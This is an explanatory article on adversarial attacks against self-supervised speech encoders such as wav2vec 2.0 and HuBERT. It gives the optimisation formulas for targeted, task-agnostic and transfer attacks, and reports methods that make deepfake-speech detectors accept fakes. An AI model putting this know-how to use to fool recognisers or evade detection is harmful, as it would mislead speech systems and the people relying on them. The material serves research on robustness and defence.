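# Adversarial vulnerability of self-supervised speech encoders such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT

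## How self-supervised speech encoders work and what it means to attack one

Self-supervised speech encoders are neural networks that learn from recordings of speech without transcripts. An encoder turns a waveform into a sequence of vectors, called representations, with one for each short stretch of audio. Other systems use these representations for speech recognition, speaker identification, the detection of spoken commands and other tasks. Two of the best known encoders are wav2vec 2.0, which Facebook AI published in 2020, and HuBERT, which followed in 2021. They appeal to developers mostly because transcribed speech is expensive and untranscribed speech is plentiful, and a developer who starts from a public encoder needs very little transcribed speech. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a word error rate of 4.8% on clean read speech, using ten minutes of transcribed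 audio (48 recordings), 53,000 hours of untranscribed audio and a separate language model.

Like other neural networks, these encoders are vulnerable to adversarial examples. To make one, an attacker computes a slight change to the input that makes the model's output wrong, though a person hears little or no difference. This vulnerability is unusually far-reaching because many tasks share one encoder and an attack computed on one model can sometimes work on another.

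### From waveform to text

A five-second speech recording at 16,000 samples a second is a list of 80,000 numbers, and wav2vec 2.0 takes this list directly as input, after at most rescaling the values.

The first seven layers are convolutional. Each slides a short filter along its input, moving five positions at a time in the first layer and two in the other six. Together, the layers produce one vector for every 5 × 2⁶ = 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds, and each vector depends on a window of 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds. They turn the five-second recording into roughly 250 vectors of 512 numbers each.

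A transformer then processes the whole sequence through a stack of layers in which every position can draw on every other. Each output vector still corresponds to its own 20 milliseconds of audio, but it now also carries information from the rest of the recording. This helps an attacker because a change in one place can disturb the output everywhere.

For speech recognition, a single linear layer on top converts each vector into scores for about thirty symbols, mainly the letters of the alphabet. This gives 250 sets of scores for a transcript of perhaps 70 characters, and nobody has recorded which character belongs to which 20 milliseconds. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves et al., 2006) introduced the usual solution, abbreviated CTC, which adds a blank symbol to the alphabet and reads the output by merging repeated symbols, then deleting the blanks. *Sequence Modeling With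 CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains that the blank allows for double letters, since the two l's in "hello" would merge into one without a blank between them.

Many different symbol sequences collapse to the same transcript, and CTC adds up the probabilities of all of them:

p(Y | X) = Σ_A Π_t p_t(a_t | X)

X is the audio, Y is the transcript, A runs over every sequence that collapses to Y, and a_t is the symbol in A at step t. A 50-character transcript without repeated letters has almost 10⁴⁰ such sequences over 100 steps. Dynamic programming makes the sum practical to compute by merging partial sequences that have reached the same character at the same step.

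This quantity is differentiable, which is as useful to attackers as it is for training. For any transcript, including one that nobody spoke, someone with the model's weights can calculate how a small change to each of the 80,000 samples would raise or lower that transcript's probability. CTC excludes very few targets, because a transcript only has to be no longer than the sequence of vectors. Here the limit is 250 characters, far more than anyone says in five seconds.

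CTC also treats the symbols as independent of one another given the audio. Hannun's example is a clip of someone saying "triple A", which a transcriber could reasonably write as "AAA". If the first letter is A, the next should be another A, but the CTC output layer can't express that dependence. Developers therefore often add a separate language model, which scores candidate transcripts by how plausible they are as text.

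### What the encoders learn to predict

Self-supervised pretraining comes first. It generally involves hiding parts of a recording and training the encoder to predict something about them from the rest. The models differ in what they predict.

In wav2vec 2.0 the hiding happens between the convolutional layers and the transformer. A random 6.5% of positions become starting points, and from each of them ten consecutive positions disappear behind a single learned placeholder vector. The spans overlap, and about 49% of a typical recording ends up masked, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. Meanwhile a side module quantises the unmasked vectors, that is, it replaces each with a choice from a finite stock. It takes one entry from each of two codebooks of 320 entries, which allows 102,400 combinations. At every masked position the transformer's output c has to lie closer to the true quantised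 vector q than to 100 distractors, which come from other masked positions in the same recording. The loss is

−log [ exp(sim(c, q)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(c, q̃)/κ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the true vector and all the distractors, and κ is a constant that Baevski and colleagues set to 0.1. A further term encourages the network to use all the codebook entries about equally often.

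HuBERT replaces wav2vec 2.0's contrastive task with classification. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first used k-means clustering on conventional acoustic features to sort the frames of the training audio into 100 groups, then trained the network to predict the group number of each masked frame. The trained network produced better features than the original acoustic ones, so they clustered vectors from its sixth transformer layer into 500 groups and trained a second time. The larger HuBERT models learned from clusters of that second network's vectors. The groups need not match real speech sounds closely. Hsu and colleagues argue that HuBERT depends more on the consistency of the labels than on their quality.

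*data2vec* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) trains two versions of one network, a "student" and a "teacher", and uses no discrete units. The teacher receives the full recording. The student receives a masked version and has to reproduce the average of the teacher's top eight layers at the masked positions. The teacher's weights Δ are a moving average of the student's weights θ, updated as Δ ← τΔ + (1 − τ)θ, with τ rising from 0.999 to 0.9999 early in training. Each target therefore contains information from the entire recording, whereas a wav2vec 2.0 target covers 25 milliseconds of it.

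WavLM learns to predict labels as HuBERT does, but some of its input is corrupted. In *WavLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) mixed background noise or a second speaker into less than half the length of some training recordings, but still took the labels from the original speech. The network therefore has to remove noise as well as predict labels. They also enlarged the training set to 94,000 hours and added podcasts, YouTube audio and European Parliament recordings to the audiobooks that dominated earlier work.

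The networks themselves barely differ. HuBERT, data2vec and WavLM all took over the seven convolutional layers of wav2vec 2.0, with the same filter widths and the same steps. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, point out that standard sizes apply across the whole family:

| Size | Transformer layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 12 | about 90 million |
| Large | 24 | about 300 million |
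| XLarge | 48 | about 1 billion |

The original wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models were trained separately, but their training audio also overlaps. Both learned from audiobooks that volunteers read for the LibriVox project, either the 960-hour LibriSpeech corpus or a larger collection of 50,000 to 60,000 hours.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

A pretrained encoder does nothing useful until somebody attaches it to a downstream task, and there are two common ways to do that.

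One way to use a pretrained encoder is to freeze it, so that its weights never change. The standard arrangement comes from *SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that ran ten tasks, from phoneme recognition to emotion recognition, on the same frozen encoder. Each task gets its own small model, or head, which reads a weighted sum of the encoder's layers, h̃ = Σ w_l h_l, with weights w_l learned for that task. Mixing the layers is useful because they hold different information. According to Chen and colleagues, the upper layers help most with recognising words and the lower ones with verifying speakers. For keyword spotting, speaker identification, intent classification and emotion recognition, Yang and colleagues averaged the vectors over time and applied one linear layer. For word recognition, they used a two-layer recurrent network.

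*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) still uses this arrangement and counts the layer weights as part of the task-specific model. In *SpeechDx* (2026), Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues froze wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and other encoders and trained a single linear layer on the output of each, for 27 tasks such as detecting Parkinson's disease or depression from speech. In systems like these, nearly all of the computation happens in a network that anyone can download.

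The alternative is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the encoder on labelled data. The public model is then the base model for a private one. In the wav2vec 2.0 recipe for speech recognition, the first 10,000 updates train only the new output layer, and later updates also train the transformer. Both this recipe and HuBERT's keep the convolutional layers fixed, so a private recogniser built this way still contains the public model's copy of them.

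### Whisper, a different design

OpenAI's Whisper, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), is the usual point of comparison. Its input is a log-mel spectrogram, which records the energy in 80 frequency bands, on a logarithmic scale, every 10 milliseconds. Two convolutional layers and a transformer encoder process the spectrogram, and a decoder then generates the text piece by piece, conditioning each piece on the audio and the text so far. The decoder is therefore also a language model, unlike a CTC output layer. Whisper has no self-supervised stage. It learned from 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, cut into 30-second segments. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that this supervision is "weak" because nobody guarantees the transcripts' accuracy. The models range from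 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters and were designed to work without fine-tuning.

### What an attacker does, and with what access

An adversarial perturbation δ is a list of numbers, one for each sample of the recording x. The attacker adds each number to its sample and submits the result, x + δ.

In an untargeted attack any wrong output will do, so the attacker looks for a δ that raises the model's loss on the correct transcript. A targeted attack has to produce one particular transcript y_t of the attacker's choosing. Olivier and colleagues write the targeted problem as

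minimise L(f(x + δ), y_t) + c‖δ‖₂², subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ε

where f is the recogniser and L its training loss. The term with c penalises the total energy of the perturbation, and ε caps the change to any single sample. The method of solution, projected gradient descent, is a loop. The attacker computes the gradient of the objective with respect to every audio sample, moves δ a small step in the direction that lowers it, trims any sample that has gone past ε, and starts again. Olivier and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds in some experiments and 10,000 in others. This is ordinary training turned round: the weights stay fixed and the audio changes. Targeted attacks are much the harder of the two, since a recogniser can go wrong in countless ways and only one of them is the attacker's sentence.

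All this supposes that the attacker can compute gradients, and whether that is so depends on access.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the whole system, both encoder and head, and can run the loop exactly as described. This shows how fragile a model is in the worst case, though few real attackers would have this much access.

An attacker may instead have access only to the encoder. *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls this a "limited-knowledge" adversary. This closely matches the SUPERB setup, where the encoder is public but the task, the layer weights, any preprocessing and the head are private. Without knowing the task, the attacker has no task loss to optimize and has to target the encoder's representations.

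The weakest attacker has access only to a different model, called the proxy. The attacker computes δ on the proxy and hopes that it also works on the target. A perturbation transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one it was computed on. Wu and colleagues call this attacker a "zero-knowledge" adversary, which slightly understates the attacker's knowledge, since the proxy may be very similar to the target.

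Fine-tuned systems fall between these last two positions. An attacker targeting a private recogniser built on a public base model lacks the recogniser's weights but has the base model's, and the two may still be identical in the convolutional layers. It therefore helps to distinguish an attack's success against the model whose weights the attacker holds, against fine-tuned copies of that model, and against models that other people trained separately. A high success rate in one case is weak evidence about the others.

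### Measuring errors and loudness

The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. If the reference is "turn the lights off" and the output is "turn lights off now please", the recogniser has deleted one word and inserted two, so the WER is 3/4, or 75%. The WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit on insertions. For example, a nine-word output that shares no words with the same reference would score 225%.

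Olivier and colleagues use WER to measure the success of both untargeted and targeted attacks. Untargeted success is the WER against the correct transcript, capped at 100%. Targeted success is one minus the WER against the attacker's transcript, with a floor of zero. Both are word-level scores averaged over recordings, so a targeted success rate of 50% can mean that a typical output had about half the attacker's words right. It does not imply that half of the recordings produced the attacker's exact transcript.

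Radford and colleagues point out that WER counts harmless differences in spelling and formatting as errors. Standardising the text before scoring lowered Whisper's WER by up to 50% on several datasets. Comparisons between Whisper and models trained on a single corpus's transcript style therefore depend partly on how the experimenters standardised the text.

For the size of a perturbation the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, in decibels:

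SNR = 10 log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²)

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared samples of the speech, its energy, and ‖δ‖² is the same for the perturbation. A higher SNR means a fainter perturbation. Moving the square out of the logarithm gives SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖), and rearranging gives the ratio of amplitudes:

‖δ‖ / ‖x‖ = 10^(−SNR/20)

At 30 dB the exponent is −1.5, so the perturbation has about 3.2% of the speech's amplitude. Squaring that gives 0.1% of its energy.

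| SNR | Amplitude relative to speech | Energy relative to speech |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 1% | 0.01% |
| 30 dB | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 20 dB | 10% | 1% |
| 10 dB | 32% | 10% |

The main experiment of Olivier and colleagues used perturbations with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. The background noise that Chen and colleagues mixed into WavLM's training audio ranged from 20 dB down to −5 dB, where the noise is stronger than the speech. Even the faintest of that noise had about three times the amplitude of a 30 dB perturbation. A perturbation is dangerous because the attacker has computed its shape to mislead the model, not because it is loud.

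SNR is only a rough guide to whether a listener would notice a perturbation, because it adds up energy over the whole recording and ignores when that energy occurs. A 30 dB perturbation spread evenly over five seconds has a thousandth of the average power of the speech throughout. If the same energy is concentrated in half a second, its power there is ten times greater, which is 20 dB measured against average speech. If that half second falls in a pause between words, there is almost no speech to cover it, and a listener may hear it plainly. SNR also weighs all frequencies equally, although the ear is more sensitive to some than to others and a loud sound can hide a faint one close to it in frequency. Two perturbations with the same SNR can therefore sound quite different, and the direct way to find out whether people notice them is to ask. Wu and colleagues did so with an XAB test, in which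 listeners hear a reference clip and two candidates and say which candidate matches the reference.

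## Attacking the encoder without knowing the task

An attacker who knows the public encoder but not the task can target only the encoder's representations. The obvious approach is to find the small perturbation that moves the representation furthest from its clean value, and hope that this also causes errors in the private system that uses the representation.

### Pushing the representation away from its clean value

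Write z(x) for the representation of a recording x. The attacker's problem is then

maximise ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

No label appears anywhere, so any recording will do, including one that nobody has transcribed. Wu and colleagues solved the problem with the basic iterative method, a simple form of projected gradient descent. It starts from the original recording, x⁰ = x, and repeats

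xⁿ⁺¹ = clip( xⁿ + α · sign( ∇‖z(xⁿ) − z(x)‖₂ ) )

The loop works as it does against a recogniser, except that it increases a distance instead of lowering a loss, and clip limits the change to each sample to ε. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so each sample moves up or down by the same step α. If ε is 0.002 and α is 0.0005, a sample that moves the same way every time reaches its limit after four rounds.

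The attack can discard the size of the gradient because the cap applies to each sample separately, so changing a less influential sample by less doesn't allow a larger change to a more influential one. Over a short distance, where the encoder behaves almost linearly, the best perturbation under this cap changes every sample by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient.

The formula has a small problem in the first round, when xⁿ = x. The distance is then at its minimum of zero, so the gradient gives no direction for increasing it. The usual remedy is to start by adding a little random noise to x. Wu and colleagues do not mention this problem.

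The attacker also has to choose which representation to change. Because the attacker does not know how a SUPERB task weights the encoder's layers, Wu and colleagues attacked the unweighted average of all layers. They also left out any preprocessing that a particular task might apply to the audio.

When distances are averaged across layers with equal weights, the layers with the largest values dominate. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* that the scale of the values varies with depth, so distances in different layers are not comparable until they are rescaled.

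Real tasks also rely on some layers much more than others. El Kheir, Samih and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Layer-wise Analysis of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, trained detectors of synthetic speech on frozen wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM encoders and examined the resulting layer weights. In the twelve-layer models, the largest weights generally fell on layers one to six. An attack that averages all the layers equally would therefore give half its weight to layers that such a detector hardly uses. The attack may still work, because each layer takes its input from the layer below and a disturbance in a low layer tends to carry upwards. But the attacker is maximising something other than what the detector depends on.

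An attacker can instead ignore the inner layers. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, maximised the squared distance between the clean and perturbed outputs of wav2vec 2.0's transformer. At 30 dB, this gave a recogniser fine-tuned from the same encoder a WER of 49%.

### The first measurement

Wu and colleagues present their 2021 experiment as the first test of this kind of attack on the SUPERB setup. They kept wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT frozen and trained heads for nine tasks. They then drew 100 recordings at random and perturbed them, doing this three times in all. For speaker verification, where the system decides whether two recordings come from the same person, they used 50 same-speaker pairs and 50 different-speaker pairs.

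Each encoder was tested with perturbations computed on itself, perturbations computed on the other encoder, and Gaussian noise of about the same strength. The noise shows how much damage a random change would do. All figures in the table are percentages, and higher is worse in rows marked "error" but better in the others.

| Task | wav2vec 2.0, attack computed on itself | wav2vec 2.0, computed on HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0, noise | HuBERT, attack computed on itself | HuBERT, computed on wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT, noise |
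|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (word error) | 19.2 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 26.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Phoneme recognition (phone error) | 28.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 18.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Speaker diarisation (error) | 17.5 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 18.4 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| Keyword spotting (accuracy) | 65.7 | 91.0 | 98.7 | 64.3 | 96.7 | 99.7 |
| Intent classification (accuracy) | 55.7 | 88.3 | 93.7 | 69.7 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
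| Emotion recognition (accuracy) | 79.3 | 87.3 | 95.7 | 78.3 | 91.0 | 99.0 |
| Speaker identification (accuracy) | 81.3 | 87.7 | 97.7 | 76.3 | 93.7 | 98.7 |
| Speaker verification (accuracy) | 91.7 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 88.3 | 96.7 | 99.7 |
| Slot filling (F1 score) | 88.6 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 76.9 | 99.4 | 99.9 |

Diarisation means working out who speaks when, and slot filling means extracting details such as a place or a time from a spoken request.

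An attacker who has the target system's encoder can lower performance on every task without knowing which task the system performs. The drop is far larger than noise alone would cause. For example, intent classification accuracy on wav2vec 2.0 falls from 100% to 55.7%.

The attack is much weaker when the perturbations are computed on a different encoder from the one being attacked. Perturbations computed on HuBERT leave wav2vec 2.0 with 88.3% accuracy on intents, a loss of 11.7 points, but plain noise alone causes a loss of 6.3. Perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0 leave HuBERT with 98.3% on intents, against 99.7% with noise. Speech recognition gives clearer evidence of transfer, since the 5.5% error rate is about eleven times the rate under noise. Some of the damage therefore transfers between the two encoders, though in most rows it is well under half.

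In these 2021 results, HuBERT is the better proxy for speech recognition. Its perturbations give wav2vec 2.0 a WER of 5.5%, while wav2vec 2.0's perturbations give HuBERT a WER of 1.9%. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found the opposite asymmetry with a different attack, in which a trained network generates the perturbations. Across twelve settings of that attack, the average WER was 11.3% when perturbations were transferred from a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser to a HuBERT one, and 8.4% the other way. Its explanation is that wav2vec 2.0's contrastive training gives its representations a more linear structure, so perturbations computed on it are less specific to the model. The attacks differ too much for either result to refute the other, but it is probably too early to explain the direction of the asymmetry by the training objective.

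### Perfect clean scores and faint noise

Without any perturbation, both encoders scored a WER of zero and an accuracy of 100% on nearly every task. Ordinary systems make more errors than this. Mousavi and colleagues tested the larger versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM on four of the same tasks and found accuracies from 67.5% to 97.0% on clean audio, with emotion recognition never above 71.2%. At 71.2% accuracy, the chance of classifying 100 randomly chosen clips correctly is less than 1 in 10¹⁴.

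Wu and colleagues call their samples random and do not explain the perfect scores. They most likely drew the samples from recordings that the systems already handled correctly. They might instead have compared the outputs under attack with the systems' own clean outputs, but then diarisation would also have started from a perfect score, and it started from an error of about 2.5%. Diarisation makes a decision for every moment of a recording, so it rarely gets a whole recording right, and there would have been few such recordings to select.

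If this reading is correct, the table measures only the errors that the attack causes on recordings the system would otherwise get right, and excludes the system's ordinary mistakes. An intent accuracy of 55.7% would then mean that the attack changed the answer on about 44% of those recordings.

The strength of the perturbations is uncertain because Wu and colleagues don't give ε, the step size or the number of rounds. They report a noise-to-signal ratio for speech recognition on wav2vec 2.0, but without a unit: 0.67 for perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0, 0.71 for those computed on HuBERT and 0.69 for Gaussian noise. If 0.67 is a plain fraction, the noise was not far below the speech in strength, and any listener would hear it. If it is a percentage of amplitude, the SNR was 43 dB, much fainter noise than the 30 dB of most later experiments. If it is a percentage of energy, the SNR was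 22 dB, which is clearly louder. The three kinds of perturbation can be compared fairly with each other because their strengths almost match, but the 2021 figures can't be compared with later ones to determine which attack was more effective for its strength.

The XAB listening test gives some idea of how audible the perturbations were. Five people judged 36 pairs of original and perturbed clips, two for each combination of encoder and task, and matched the reference correctly 58.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the two versions are hard to tell apart, which seems right, but it is not impossible. If each listener judged every pair, they were correct in 106 of 180 trials, and guessing alone would do that well only about one time in a hundred. People who heard the difference in roughly 18% of trials and guessed in the rest would be expected to get the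 same score.

### When a moved representation changes the answer

Wu and colleagues also measured how far the representations moved. For each recording they divided the distance between the clean and perturbed representations by the length of the clean one, and then averaged. These are the figures for speech recognition on wav2vec 2.0:

| Perturbation | Displacement | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Computed on wav2vec 2.0 | 81.2% | 19.2% |
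| Computed on HuBERT | 58.1% | 5.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 30.4% | 0.5% |

Larger shifts in the representation come with more errors, as the attacker hoped, but the relation is far from proportional. Gaussian noise moves the representation by nearly a third of its length and causes almost no errors. Perturbations computed on HuBERT move it about twice as far and cause eleven times as many errors as the noise.

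This is roughly what one would expect if each answer had some slack. Mousavi and colleagues make the idea exact for a frozen encoder with a linear head. Such a head gives every class k a score w_k · z + b_k and picks the class with the highest score. Between the correct class y and a rival j there is a boundary where the two scores are equal, and the distance from z to that boundary is

m_j = [ (w_y − w_j) · z + b_y − b_j ] / ‖w_y − w_j‖₂

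The margin m is the smallest of these distances over all rivals. If a perturbation moves the representation by r, the answer can't change as long as

‖r‖₂ < m

because the representation has to reach a boundary before the answer changes, and the nearest boundary is m away. The condition works in one direction only. A movement shorter than the margin is always harmless, while a longer one may or may not do damage.

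Suppose that a system distinguishes the words "yes" and "no" using a representation of just two numbers, and that the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is 3z₁ + 4z₂ − 5. A recording of "yes" has the representation (3, 4). The difference in scores is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The length of the vector (3, 4) formed by the two coefficients is 5, so the margin is 20/5 = 4. Here are three movements of the representation:

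| Movement | Length | New representation | Score difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.8, −2.4) | 3 | (1.2, 1.6) | 5 | yes |
| (−2.7, −3.6) | 4.5 | (0.3, 0.4) | −2.5 | no |
| (8, −6) | 10 | (11, −2) | 20 | yes |

The movement of length 3 points straight at the boundary but falls short, while the movement of length 4.5 in the same direction crosses it. The movement of length 10 runs parallel to the boundary, so it leaves the score difference unchanged. Since the clean representation has length 5, Wu and colleagues would record these as displacements of 60%, 90% and 200%. An attacker who wanted only displacement would choose the movement of length 10 and fail to change the prediction.

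In real encoders, a long movement can miss a boundary in many more directions. The twelve-layer models produce vectors of 768 numbers, so for any one boundary, one direction leads straight to it and the other 767 run alongside it. A movement in a random direction would typically have only 1/√768, or about 3.6%, of its length pointing towards or away from a given boundary. The attack instead moves the vector in the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive. Those directions may well matter to many tasks, but the attack's objective doesn't steer the movement towards a boundary.

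### Why some tasks suffer more than others

In Wu and colleagues' results for wav2vec 2.0, intent classification loses 44 points, keyword spotting 34, emotion recognition 21 and speaker identification 19. All four tasks use a linear layer on a time average as their head, so the condition above applies to them directly. The differences in these drops must come from the size of the margins, the direction of the movement and the layers each task relies on.

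More classes mean more boundaries that a shifted representation could cross. This could explain why keyword spotting, with twelve classes, did worse than emotion recognition, with four. It does not explain why speaker identification, which chooses from a large set of known speakers, did best of the four tasks. Wu and colleagues did not measure margins, so their experiment can't separate the possible causes.

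Averaging over time protects these tasks a little. If the attack pushes the vectors for two moments in opposite directions, the changes cancel in the average. Mousavi and colleagues prove that, within one layer, the average can't move further than the root-mean-square movement of the individual vectors. In speech recognition, the head produces an output at every step instead of averaging over time.

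Speaker verification has a different advantage because half of its test pairs come from different speakers. An attack that only pushes a voice away from its clean representation isn't designed to make it resemble another speaker's voice, so most of these pairs should stay correct. If all the errors fell on the same-speaker pairs, an overall accuracy of 91.7% would mean an accuracy of about 83% on those pairs. Wu and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the two kinds of pairs.

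Some of the apparent difference also comes from the units. A WER of 19.2% looks milder than an intent accuracy of 55.7%, but WER is measured over words and intent accuracy over whole recordings. If word errors were independent, a ten-word sentence would have an 88% chance of containing at least one error.

The table therefore does not rank how secure the tasks are. Under task-aware attacks at 30 dB, none of the undefended encoders that Mousavi and colleagues tested kept more than 7.5% robust accuracy on any task. The lowest figure was always for speaker identification, one of the more robust tasks in 2021.

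### Giving the movement a direction

The best direct comparison between displacement and task-aware attacks comes from the same experiments, but it used a wav2vec 2.0 model that Mousavi and colleagues had already trained to resist attack. They gave every attack the same budget of 30 dB, 50 rounds and two restarts. One attack maximised displacement. Two task-aware attacks differentiated through the head, one to raise the classification loss and the other to shrink the margin. The table gives the model's accuracy under each attack.

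| Task | No attack | Displacement attack | Stronger of the two attacks on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | 92.3% | 76.7% | 68.4% |
| Intent classification | 91.6% | 84.6% | 68.3% |
| Speaker identification | 83.6% | 51.8% | 40.5% |
| Emotion recognition | 64.0% | 44.3% | 32.1% |

The displacement attack lowers the intent classification score by 7 points, and the margin attack lowers it by 23. The 7-point drop overstates what displacement would achieve for an attacker who doesn't know the task, because the attack here moved the task's own weighted sum of layers instead of an equal average. However, this encoder had been trained to keep its representations stable, which probably weakens displacement more than the other attacks, so the gap could be smaller on an ordinary encoder.

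An attacker who doesn't know the task can still target a particular answer by making one input's representation match another's. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a perturbation δ that makes the representation of x + δ almost equal to that of a reference input x_t. If the search succeeds, any head will give the two inputs the same answer, whatever the task. Lei and colleagues tested ten image encoders but no speech encoders, using a trained network to produce the perturbation for each picture. When the attacker's pictures and the downstream task came from the same collection of small photographs, the attack produced the reference's answer practically every time. The average success rate fell to 61% when the task used a different collection, of animal photographs.

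Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, had already used a similar method on speech, for a different purpose. They computed perturbations on DeepSpeech 2, an older recogniser, and added a term that brings the audio's representation in a self-supervised encoder closer to that of a recording of someone speaking the target sentence. The encoder's lower layers worked better than its upper ones, and WavLM worked better than wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT.

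Jin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed more than half of the characters in the transcript, so it didn't have to produce the target sentence. Adding the extra term to a standard attack raised its success rate from 12.5% to 38.5% on a commercial recogniser from Alibaba, and from 29.5% to 60.0% on Whisper. The SNR stayed at 8.8 dB, so louder noise doesn't explain the gain. But at 8.8 dB, the perturbation has more than a third of the speech's amplitude, and the recordings scored only 1.7 on an automatic quality scale from 1 to 5. The noise is easy to hear, so the result concerns a different problem from the near-inaudible changes of 2021.

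### Attacks on deepfake detectors

Researchers who attack other systems built on these encoders now mostly target detectors of synthetic speech and singing. They usually measure a detector's performance by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where it rejects genuine recordings as often as it accepts fakes. A detector that guesses at random has an equal error rate of 50%.

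These detectors are sensitive even to changes that aren't designed to fool them. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) tested detectors built on frozen encoders against 24 kinds of signal processing, such as noise, resampling and filtering. The average equal error rate was between 12.8% and 14.8%, but it was much higher for some changes that are easy to hear. Noise as loud as the speech raised it to 31% for HuBERT and 36% for wav2vec 2.0. The worst change for WavLM was removing everything below 2.5 kHz, which raised the rate to 71%, worse than the 50% expected by chance.

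In *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on 24 detectors of synthetic singing. They built the detectors by combining each of eight encoders, from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and UniSpeech families, with three kinds of head. The attacker has no access to these detectors and cannot even submit recordings to see their outputs, but does know the task and trains proxy detectors on another part of the same dataset.

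Each of the attack's 30 rounds has two steps. The attacker first takes a trial step that moves the representation from wav2vec 2.0 Base away from its clean value, as in the displacement attack. From the point it reaches, the attacker computes the gradient of

−z_base(x + δ) · z₀ + γ z_det(x + δ) · z₁

and changes δ so as to lower it. Here z_base comes from a frozen encoder and z_det from one fine-tuned to detect fakes, both scaled to length one, and z₀ and z₁ are their values for the original recording. The first term keeps the perturbed recording close to the original in the frozen encoder. The second pushes it away from the original in the fine-tuned one. The last layer of a frozen encoder hardly separates real singing from fake, with equal error rates of 51% to 56%, so Liao and colleagues treat it as a record of the musical content. They treat the fine-tuned representation as a record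 of the traces that synthesis leaves behind. The attack worked best with the two terms in balance, at γ = 1.

On average, the attack made the detectors accept 89.4% of the fakes they had previously caught. The weakest result was 54.8%, on one of the detectors built on HuBERT Large, and the strongest was 98.8%, on one built on WavLM Large. Against detectors that used an encoder without fine-tuning, the success rate was close to 100%.

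The comparison with simpler attacks complicates the case against displacement. Ordinary projected gradient descent on the proxies' classification loss, a task-aware attack, averages a success rate of only 49% over the same 24 detectors. In a separate test, Liao and colleagues ran each step of their own method alone. The full attack averaged 86.7% in that test. The displacement step alone did 9.2 points worse, fooling the detectors about 78% of the time, and the other step alone reached 85.7%.

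Knowing the task helps when the attacker also has the head, because the attacker can then aim at its decision boundary. A proxy head has a different boundary, and the shortest path across it may run nearly parallel to the target's. Displacing the representation doesn't depend on the proxy's boundary. It also suits this task because there are only two classes, so any movement that takes a fake out of the "fake" region puts it in the "genuine" one.

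The perturbations were faint but sometimes audible. They averaged 23.6 dB on a measure close to the signal-to-noise ratio. Liao and colleagues asked 20 volunteers with a background in music to compare attacked clips with the originals, and the volunteers heard no difference in about 75% of the comparisons.

Choosing layers that the attacker neglected may not protect a defender. *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (2026) measured detection separately at each layer of WavLM, on synthetic speech that included recordings treated with adversarial filters. Detection of the filtered recordings failed at every layer. Attackers tune one type of filter to raise a detector's score for genuineness and another to match a target speaker's voice in a verification system.

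## Attacks on a public model that reach its fine-tuned copies

A change to the audio that disturbs a public encoder often also disturbs its fine-tuned copies, even when the developer keeps their weights secret. This happens because fine-tuning starts from the public weights and often changes them only slightly.

### How much of an attack survives fine-tuning

Let L_t be the fine-tuned model's loss on the correct transcript, and g_t the gradient of that loss with respect to the audio samples. For a small perturbation δ,

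L_t(x + δ) ≈ L_t(x) + δ · g_t

The attacker can't calculate g_t, but can calculate g_b, the corresponding gradient for the base model. With a cap on the perturbation's total energy, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, the best small perturbation against the base model is δ = ε g_b / ‖g_b‖₂. Substituting it into the first formula gives

increase in L_t ≈ ε ‖g_t‖₂ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the copy's own weights would achieve ε ‖g_t‖₂, so cos θ is the fraction of the white-box effect that remains. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result for any pair of proxy and target. The factor ‖g_t‖₂ measures how sensitive the target is, and the attacker has no influence over it. The cosine depends on the choice of proxy. A base model is a good choice because the two networks are identical when fine-tuning begins, apart from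 any new output layer.

An attack can transfer even when the cosine is small. In a five-second recording with 80,000 samples, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√80,000, or 0.0035, with any given gradient. A cosine of 0.2 gives a fifth of the white-box effect, but that is more than fifty times the typical effect of random noise with the same energy.

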